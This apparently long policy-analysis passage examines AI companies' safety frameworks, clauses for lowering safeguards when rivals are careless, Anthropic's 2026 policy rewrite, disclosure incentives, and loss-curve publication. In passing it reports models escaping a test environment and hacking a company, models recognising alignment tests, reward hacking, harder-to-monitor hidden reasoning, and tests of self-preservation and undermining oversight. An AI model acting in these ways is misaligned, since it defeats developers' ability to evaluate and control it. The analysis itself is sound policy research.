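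The Seoul promise explains the frameworks published in February 2025 better than copying does. Google DeepMind published a second version of its framework on the 4th, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first that month, Amazon on the day the Paris summit opened. Copying alone is unlikely to have produced such a cluster just before a deadline. But the promise did not lead every company to act, since METR counted eight signatories still without a framework at the end of the year.

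Regulation came too late to have caused most of this. California passed its law in September 2025, and lawmakers there and elsewhere drew on frameworks that companies had already written. Some companies may have been anticipating the law, since acting early gives a company more influence over the eventual rules, as GovAI points out. Legal duties now help keep the frameworks in place. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices met the Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

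### Permission to lower safeguards

The most detailed clause for lowering safeguards is in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. It covers the case in which another developer's model reaches one of the framework's two danger levels, High or Critical, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then reduce its own safeguards in that area on four conditions:

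1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
2. It judges that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

In its announcement, OpenAI described the trigger as a rival releasing a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a rival that has only developed one, which would be much harder to confirm because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

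If the fourth condition works as intended, two companies with this clause cannot lead each other to keep weakening their safeguards. How well it works depends on how well the first condition is met. Suppose both companies start at 10 on some scale of strictness. If each sees the other's safeguards clearly, neither has grounds to lower its own. But suppose each sees only four fifths of the other's safeguards, since companies keep some security measures secret, and lowers its own to half a point above what it sees. The first company sees 8 and drops to 8.5. The second then sees 6.8 and drops to 7.3. If this continues, both end up near 2.5, although each believed at every step that it was the stricter of the two.

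The same condition makes the clause a weak threat. A company that skimps on safeguards saves money and time, and OpenAI could take away some of that advantage by skimping too. But because OpenAI promises to remain stricter, the rival would keep part of its advantage, and the public would bear most of the added risk. OpenAI doesn't present the clause as a threat, and instead justifies it by saying that its own safeguards do less good when a rival's equally dangerous model lacks them.

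GovAI found that at least six companies explicitly or implicitly measured risk relative to their competitors' models. The table gives the wording in force in October 2025.

| Company | Date of text | How rivals' models come in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May lower its safeguards on the four conditions above |
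| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

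Only the first three provide for lowering a safeguard in response to another developer's model. Under Meta's rule, a rival's release could keep a model from being classed as critical, which may have the same effect without Meta having to announce a reduction. Microsoft and Amazon may intend only the usual check of whether a model makes any difference to the risk.

These passages spread faster than the frameworks had. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this into the clause in the table. Google DeepMind added a sentence in February 2025 making its adoption of some measures depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and OpenAI added its clause in April. Google DeepMind removed its sentence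 that September but kept the milder wording about security. Companies may have copied one another's exceptions, as they had copied one another's rules, or they may have reached the same idea separately as competition made strict safeguards look like a greater disadvantage.

Anthropic replaced its clause in February 2026. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework because more capable models needed a broader approach.

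### Whether matching a careless rival is harmless

The argument for lowering safeguards is that a terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. GovAI accepts that this is intuitively reasonable but lists the assumptions it depends on. The terrorist must know that the careless company's model can help and be able to switch to it easily, and using both models must be no more useful than using one. The last assumption is the least likely to hold, because one model may be good at a step the other can't do. Terrorists may also use the best-known product, in which case its safeguards matter even when a more obscure model has none.

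The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people harmed depends on how many use it, so a second careless company adds to the total. The risk also grows with each model that might escape human control. In GovAI's example, one model has a 1 percent chance of causing such an event, a second could double the probability, and the two might make each other more dangerous. OpenAI's second condition, if applied strictly, would forbid a reduction in such cases.

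A company also has to judge its rival correctly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards before it had established whether the model needed them. If a developer can't settle that question with full access to its own model, it is unlikely to settle it for a competitor's model from press releases and published test results, which may be incomplete or flattering. Safeguards are harder to judge than capabilities, because some operate before release and others are secret. Mistakes will probably be biased, because a company under commercial pressure has reason to overestimate both the danger of its rival's model and the quality of its own precautions.

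Small increases in risk can add up even when companies judge each one accurately. If ten decisions in a row each raise total risk by 2 percent, which every company might fairly call negligible, the total ends up 22 percent higher. GovAI notes that other industries do not reason this way. An airline could not persuade a regulator to let it cut maintenance because a competitor had more crashes.

The risk of lawsuits may discourage companies from using the clauses. A company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it has shown that it foresaw the danger, and GovAI thinks this could strengthen a case against it. OpenAI would also have to announce the reduction, which would give a plaintiff the date. A company could respond to a careless rival more quietly by writing a less demanding framework next time.

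### Anthropic changes the starting point

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's main argument in the policy (2026) is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could then be less safe than if it had not paused. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

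Anthropic therefore divided its policy in two. One part sets out what it promises to do whatever its rivals do, mainly maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections and publish safety goals and regular risk reports. The more demanding measures are now recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model. That is roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which describes the fifth as not currently possible.

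The part about a collective problem is sound, but the claim that a lone pause could make things worse needs more support. In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow down somewhat when one laboratory does. A lone pause would increase the danger only if the company that pauses contributes something its rivals would not replace, such as better safety research. Anthropic may be right that it is such a company, but any developer would like to believe this of itself and could make the same argument.

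An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, a term with a demanding definition. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if progress normally multiplied a model's effective computing power by 9 each year, the doubled pace would multiply it by about 81. The July revision clarified that a steady pace does not count, even if progress would slow down without AI.

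| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead with a highly capable model, or is about to have one | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release until it has one or no longer believes its lead is significant |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every one of them can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
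| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard | Strong evidence of the improvement, and that Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic has to know about models that its rivals have not released. Satellite pictures might reveal a rival's new data centre, but not its better algorithm. The second situation requires evidence about the internal security and testing of every relevant rival, so one secretive company can keep the promise from taking effect. If five rivals each had an independent, even chance of providing convincing evidence, all five would do so only about 3 percent of the time. Published documents might be enough only in the third situation, because it concerns one safeguard at one company. The third is also the only situation that can apply when nobody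 has or is about to have a highly capable model, and the only one without a promise to delay.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. In the policy's introduction, it warns about a case between the first two situations, in which a rival is close behind and has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. If it went ahead despite high risk across the industry and justified this by comparing itself with rivals, it would have to publish what it knew about their models and safeguards. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, would have to approve the decision. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

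### Two companies that wait for each other

Williams and Freund describe the change as a shift in Anthropic's starting point. Under its old policy, the company started with strong safeguards and might weaken them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will add the stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

The invented developers Alder and Birch can show why the starting point matters. Every three months, each chooses strong or basic safeguards, with the payoffs of the stag hunt described earlier. Each gets 3 if both choose strong safeguards and 2 if both choose basic ones. If only one chooses strong safeguards, it gets 0 and the other gets 2.5. Each developer keeps the safeguards it starts with unless it has proof that its rival has chosen the other kind.

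| Alder and Birch | Each can see the other's safeguards | Neither can see |
|---|---|---|
| Both start high | Both stay strong | Both stay strong |
| Both start low | Both stay basic | Both stay basic |
| Alder starts high, Birch starts low | Whoever reacts first decides | Alder strong, Birch basic |

With good information, each company copies the other under both rules. The rules differ only in the first move and in what a company does when it has no proof. If Alder starts with strong safeguards and Birch with basic ones, both end up with strong safeguards if Birch responds first and basic ones if Alder does. If they respond at the same time, they keep swapping levels.

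Anthropic's worry about its old policy corresponds to the bottom right of the table, where Alder carries the burden of strong safeguards indefinitely because it can't prove that Birch has none. The worry about the new policy corresponds to the middle row. Both companies would prefer that both have strong safeguards, but each waits for the other to adopt them first, so neither ever does. Better monitoring doesn't help, because it only confirms to each company that the other hasn't adopted them.

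One company has to adopt strong safeguards first, and it may lose less by doing so than it seems. If Alder tries them for one quarter, it gets 0 instead of 2. If Birch follows, Alder gets 3 instead of 2 in every quarter after that. Over ten further quarters, the trial is worthwhile if Birch has more than a 20 percent chance of following, whereas in a game played only once Alder would need to be 80 percent sure that Birch would adopt strong safeguards too. This assumes that Birch can see the change and that Alder can reverse it after one quarter without lasting harm. If falling behind for three months could lose Alder the race for good, it risks far more than 2 by going first.

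Under Anthropic's appendix, Anthropic goes first when it has a clear lead, which is when doing so puts it at the least disadvantage. In a close race, no company has such a lead. If two companies at the same level both adopted the appendix, neither would have to delay until it had strong evidence about the other's safeguards. Their promise to match a better safeguard might still lead them to adopt each other's cheap measures, but expensive ones, such as security against state attackers, would remain recommendations.

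Companies are more likely to hold back on safeguards when there are more of them, because a single careless developer can be enough to permit it. OpenAI's clause lets the others lower their safeguards if one developer is careless, and Anthropic's second situation releases Anthropic from raising its own if that developer is near the frontier. A company that wants to avoid either outcome can make its safeguards easy for rivals to check. Anthropic gives this as one purpose of the appendix, saying that such commitments may help to avoid an accidental race to the bottom if other developers invest in demonstrating their safety, as Anthropic intends to.

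### The dispute over the broken promise

Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took this as a binding promise to pause, although a footnote made an exception in case rivals were careless. When Anthropic removed the commitment, some of them accused it of having made the promise look firmer than it was, and said they would trust its new promises less. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it.

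The defence of dropping the pledge is that keeping it would also have misled people. Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had when the stricter requirements came due. It could have paused and, by its own account, lost its influence on safety. It could have kept the pledge and then used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its contribution to the danger was small. Or it could have dropped the pledge and explained why. They prefer the third option, though their initial reaction was "rather negative".

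The old rule also gave everyone involved a reason to avoid finding Anthropic's models dangerous, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could stop the company's work. The evidence was ambiguous enough to allow this. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer studies still did not show that the risk was high. A company is more likely to report such results honestly if doing so does not trigger a penalty it imposed on itself.

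This is a good argument for changing the policy, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. People who judged Anthropic by its pledge between 2023 and 2026, including employees and rivals deciding how strict to be, had worse information than they thought. Anthropic also withdrew the pledge before its most demanding requirements applied. The pledge had worked while it was easier to keep, and Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop the ASL-3 safeguards activated in May 2025. Rivals can reasonably conclude that a pledge like this is reliable until it becomes very hard to keep, which is when they would most need to rely on it.

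Whether companies would keep such a pledge also depends partly on what they say about it publicly. In a stag hunt, a company that expects the others to give way has good reason to give way too. Anthropic's public explanation that it could not hold out alone was honest, but it may have made the others less willing to hold out. Williams and Freund worry that competitors will cite Anthropic's change to excuse weakening their own commitments, without adopting its new forms of disclosure. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum investment in its safety goals, and that, given its reasoning, it is obliged to campaign harder for regulation.

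A conditional promise can give a rival more reason to cooperate than an unconditional one. If Alder will use strong safeguards whatever happens, Birch gains nothing by using them too unless it fears the danger itself. Birch has a further reason to use them if Alder will do so only when Birch does. For this to work, Birch must be able to meet the condition and Alder must be able to verify that it has. Anthropic's second situation meets these requirements poorly at present, because it depends on every relevant rival and on evidence that companies seldom publish.

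### Pauses without a condition

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI did not describe any of these decisions as depending on what competitors were doing. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level.

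OpenAI's pause is weak evidence against the strongest version of the defence of Anthropic, which is that no developer would ever carry out such a pledge alone. The evidence is weak because the pause lasted only two weeks, other research continued, and OpenAI had its reputation and its own systems to protect after a public hacking incident. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the industry needed to start building tools to coordinate such slowdowns between laboratories and countries.

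Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 30 November 2026). Amodei described Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and called for laws that would slow all frontier AI developers. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

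Both companies accepted delays that their competitor clauses did not require, so the clauses are a poor guide to the minimum a company will do on its own. The pauses don't show a norm either, because each company had its own reasons and neither made its pause depend on the other's. The evidence for a norm would be stronger if a rival held back a finished model during Anthropic's pause and released it once Anthropic resumed.

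## Publishing benchmark scores, evaluations and risk reports

A company can apply a competitor clause only if it knows how capable and how well protected its rivals' models are. Most of what it knows comes from documents its rivals choose to publish. They contain a good deal about what a model can do and much less about how its developer built it.

### What comes with a new model

Most launches begin with a table comparing the new model's benchmark scores with those of competing models. The system card, which some companies call a model card, adds safety tests. For example, testers try to get the model to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and check whether it deceives people when it has a reason to. In a risk report, like those Anthropic now promises, a developer assesses the overall danger from all its models.

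Some documents from 2026 also describe how developers use their own models. In a July note on AI's contribution to AI research, METR (2026) cites the system card for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic tries to separate that contribution from the effects of human work and extra computing power. Google published data on its internal AI use in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI has published similar figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares both companies' figures with benchmark-based forecasts of how long a task a model can finish 80 percent of the time. The forecasts were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Employees' tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing. But both companies published numbers that make their models look less impressive, which a purely promotional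 document would have left out.

Developers have become more secretive about their models' size and training compute. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size as 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Other developers that keep their models' parameters private came to withhold these details too.

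A company that lets anyone download a model can't hide its size. Alibaba puts it in the name: Qwen3.5-27B, a Chinese model that was on sale in November 2026, has 27 billion parameters. If the developer also gives the amount of training text, outsiders can estimate the compute, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Epoch AI did this for a DeepSeek model of May 2024:

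21 billion parameters in use at a time × 8.1 trillion tokens × 6 ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI found no published size for GLM-4, another Chinese model released the following month, and had only someone else's guess of 200 billion parameters.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed some information about its training compute, which it had previously kept private. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article by 机器之心, reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. This gives an upper limit for most of the models but no exact figure for any of them. It also suggests that counting a rival's data centres is an unreliable way to judge it, since a developer can evidently stay at the frontier without an enormous training run.

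### How silence comes to look bad

Companies can all disclose without an agreement or even a norm. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the argument in 1981. Suppose that companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each company knows its own quality and can prove it for free, and that customers pay according to the quality they expect. If no company discloses, customers assume each one is average, or 50. Companies above 50 then gain by proving their quality. That leaves the silent companies between 0 and 50, so customers assume each of those is 25, and companies between 25 and 50 disclose too. This repeats until even the weakest companies have nothing to gain from silence.

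If disclosure costs 10, a company compares its quality minus 10 with the value of staying silent. Let t be the quality at which the two are equal. The silent companies then lie between 0 and t and average t/2, so

t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20.

| Round | Silence taken as (free) | Still silent (free) | Silence taken as (cost 10) | Still silent (cost 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | below 50 | 50 | below 60 |
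| 2 | 25 | below 25 | 30 | below 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | below 12.5 | 20 | below 30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | below 6.25 | 15 | below 25 |
| In the end | 0 | nobody | 10 | below 20 |

The cut-off is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 nobody discloses.

This makes it harder to tell whether companies are following a norm. In the model, a company with a quality of 40 discloses only because better companies have done so. If they all stopped, customers would again assume that a silent company had a quality of 50, so it would stop too. Its conduct depends on what the others do, as it would under a tacit norm, but it isn't counting on them to continue. The difference should show in how rivals react when a good company stops disclosing. In the model they are pleased, because customers now think less of that company, whereas companies following a norm would have a reason to complain.

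The argument also depends on customers being suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which they were not, and in which people with poor results did stay silent. Suppose half of all customers draw the right conclusion from silence and the other half assume any silent company is average. Companies below 33 now stay silent even when disclosure is free. With a cost of 10, all companies below 47 stay silent.

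### Why safety results fit the argument badly

The model works best for benchmark scores, which customers can read at a glance. Few customers can judge a long account of biological weapons tests, and the tests are hard to interpret. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the people doing it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even capability tests are becoming less able to measure what models can do.

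Models increasingly recognise safety tests, too. In November 2026 METR published a study in which AI agents examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model may therefore score well on alignment because it is well behaved or because it recognises the test. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score of four recent Claude models in Anthropic's automated alignment audit, but it also showed the most awareness of being tested.

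Companies choose their own tests, so their results aren't on a common scale. They can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a company runs five independent tests, each equally likely to produce any score from 0 to 100. The average score is 50, but if the company publishes only its best result, the published score will average about 83. A careful company may also look worse than a careless one because it searches harder and finds more faults, so a reader who doesn't know how hard each company searched would favor the careless one.

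Disclosure also helps rivals. If that raises the cost of publishing from 10 to 30, all companies with a quality below 60 stay silent. The best companies may also give away the most by publishing. If publishing loses a company 60 percent of what its quality is worth, one with a quality of 100 gets 40 by publishing and 50 by staying silent along with everyone else, so nobody publishes. Safety methods are different because the public gains when rivals copy them, though the company that paid for the research may not.

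### Late, missing and selective reports

Several companies released prominent models in 2025 before they had published safety results for them.

| Model | Release | First substantial safety report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 17 September, in a paper in *Nature* |
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, at first a short model card |
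| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card; some results on a web page in May |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August |

Google explained its omission by calling its March release experimental. OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a system card. That reasoning leaves a company to decide for itself when the practice applies. xAI published its card six weeks after launch, when researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had already publicly criticised its absence. DeepSeek added its safety evaluation for a scientific journal after the referees asked for more detail. Pressure therefore seems to have worked at least sometimes, though in DeepSeek's case it came from referees and not from competitors.

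A longer series of measurements also goes against the idea that disclosure spreads by itself. Researchers led from Stanford have graded AI developers on transparency since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score out of 100 rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024 and then fell to 40. Training data and training compute were among the weakest areas. Part of the fall came from new questions and from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI entering the index for the first time, so it does not mean that the typical company now publishes a third less than it used to.

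IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, while the big frontier developers scored in between. Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for the top. In the simple model, a company either proves its quality or doesn't, so there are no middling scores. In practice, a company can publish a document but leave out the most useful parts.

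Outside evaluators could correct for this if they were free to publish what they found. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) recounts an October 2026 Reuters report that the two companies had sought control over what independent auditors could publish. Anthropic admitted that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI said its cuts protected confidential information. That concern may be genuine, since an evaluator with deep access will see trade secrets. But a company's right to approve reports makes every favourable report less convincing, even if the company never uses that right, because readers can't tell whether it removed unfavourable findings.

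A month later OpenAI announced that staff from METR and three other outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for publication, disclosure periods, conflicts of interest and disputes. These protocols improve on case-by-case negotiation, mainly because readers can find out in advance what an assessor may say and when.

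### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. They gave each other special access with some safety filters relaxed, and looked at how readily the models flattered users, helped with misuse, tried to preserve themselves or undermined human oversight. The aim was to find out what kinds of bad behaviour the models were inclined to, and OpenAI stressed that the tests were not full assessments of what a determined attacker could do.

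Neither company found a seriously misaligned model. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models were more cautious, but often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

VentureBeat concluded more simply that models trained to reason at length, including o4-mini, resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) better than general chat models do. The two accounts can both be true, because a model can resist a clever trick and still comply with a plain request, but they show that a customer would learn little from a single ranking. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, which makes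 them safer or less useful depending on the question.

The companies said they wanted to make evaluation more accountable and, in Anthropic's words, to "establish production-ready best practices" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*). Each took a risk by letting a competitor look for its faults and publish them, but the risk was limited because the models were already on the market and both companies released their findings at the same time.

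Anthropic and OpenAI did not make joint testing a habit. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after the tests in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that month that the two companies had come close to a second round of tests. The deal fell through after reaching the contracts stage, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

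Mutual testing required each company to get the other's explicit permission and special access, so it was never a tacit norm. This also made it fragile, because two companies have to agree on who sees what before either can begin, while a company can publish a system card on its own. Outside assessors can do some of this testing without either company opening its models to a competitor.

### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

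On 22 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed information about pretraining loss, which leading developers normally keep private. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is 0.69 when p is one half and 0.11 when p is nine tenths. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these penalties, so a lower loss means better prediction.

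OpenAI gave loss figures for 13 models from GPT-3.5 onward, tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than a year at the later one.

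METR puts the multiple at roughly four to ten, depending on how one draws the lines. To explain the bend, the forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the steep section is catching up, and OpenAI can't repeat it. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes further doubts about a change in how the models split text into tokens and about the small amount of test data.

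METR found no matching bend in two indexes that combine many benchmarks. In December, its researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and that improving this ability can raise benchmark scores even when the loss barely changes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this explanation is a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

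OpenAI published the curve to support a proposal by its chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants developers to compare their models by loss and base shared safety standards on it. Developers would adopt common limits, using loss and other measures, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is attractive as a focal point because it is a single number, developers can measure it before the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, and it doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do.

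Twelve days later Anthropic published its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind". But he rejected loss as the main basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. The figures for OpenAI's models illustrate this omission. The last column shows Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, one of the two that METR consulted.

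| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how training ends or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. This would hardly affect sales, because customers don't choose a model by its loss. To lower its score on a capability index, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

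He also fears that capping pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue rewards in unintended ways. As evidence he cites the alignment audit of four Claude models, in which the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak, because the audit covered only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice it was being tested. He concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. His argument against relying on loss alone is stronger than his argument that capping loss would be dangerous.

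### Reciprocity or advertising

Kaplan's reply is the clearest sign so far of one developer disclosing because another had. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", so publishing it passes the test of a real sacrifice, and Anthropic answered with the same kind of data. But others had also pressed for a reply. Cotra, of METR, hoped other companies would follow, and thezvi called on Anthropic to publish its figures or explain what was wrong with the measure. Anthropic did both. OpenAI also did not say it would stop publishing if nobody answered. This single exchange may be the start of a norm, but calls for Google to join in had no visible result by early December.

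Both releases also worked as advertising. Anthropic's charts included an unreleased model from November that scored 186.3 on its capability index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the best model it was selling. Recruits, investors and rivals could see that Anthropic had a stronger model than the ones it sold. OpenAI linked a loss of about 0.76 to its breakthroughs in mathematics and said that further transformative capabilities should follow between 0.68 and 0.7, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Competitors may treat that range as a target, even if regulators take it as a warning. If loss kept falling at the rate METR measured, OpenAI would reach 0.7 about two and a half months after its November model.

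Ordinary capability scores have even less to do with restraint. Between March 2025 and March 2026, nine models in succession took the lead on Epoch AI's capability index, about one every six weeks. Seven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Companies would probably have raced without a public scoreboard, since customers compare models anyway, but with one, each company knew exactly what score it had to beat. The nine scores were very close, and in the races that Emery-Xu et al. model, states that learn they are close in capability take more safety risks to win.

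Loss figures could do more for safety than a leaderboard if they showed whether each company was keeping to a limit. They can't yet do this across companies, because OpenAI tested its models on its own private code and Anthropic used different data. Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 therefore don't show which company is ahead, and outsiders can't check either figure. Each company could still set a limit on its own scale, and thezvi thinks the trend within one family of models matters most at first. A shared limit would require the same test text, the same scoring and some way to keep the text out of everyone's training data. Companies are unlikely to agree on all of this without talking to each other.

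## What a company loses when it breaks an unwritten norm

In the repeated game, a company that breaks restraint loses only its rivals' future restraint. Real companies also depend on employees, customers, investors and governments, any of whom might make a breach expensive. Suppose a breach brings a one-in-four chance of an outside penalty worth 4, an expected cost of 1. With the earlier payoffs (3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 5 for racing alone) and detection after one period, restraint holds if

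2d / (1 − d) + 1 ≥ 2.

The left side is the future restraint the company would lose plus the expected penalty, and the right side is its immediate gain. The penalty lowers the minimum d that sustains restraint from 0.5 to 0.33. If a breach wins a decisive lead worth 20 per period, the same penalty lowers the minimum only from 0.895 to 0.889. Outside penalties of this size can protect a norm against ordinary commercial temptation, but they do little to restrain a company that thinks it is about to win the race.

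Most documented cases concern companies' written pledges, because outsiders can rarely prove that a company broke an unwritten rule. These cases are still the best guide to who reacts to a broken norm and how strongly.

### Who could make a breach expensive

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Internal decisions, often before anyone else | Object, leak, resign or refuse to join |
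| Customers | How the product behaves, and the headlines | Switch to a competitor |
| Investors | Accounts and some internal plans | Withhold money, press the board, sometimes sue |
| Journalists | Published documents and what insiders tell them | Publicise the breach |
| Outside graders | Published documents and answers to surveys | Lower a grade |
| Governments | Whatever the law lets them demand | Sue, restrict sales, cancel contracts |
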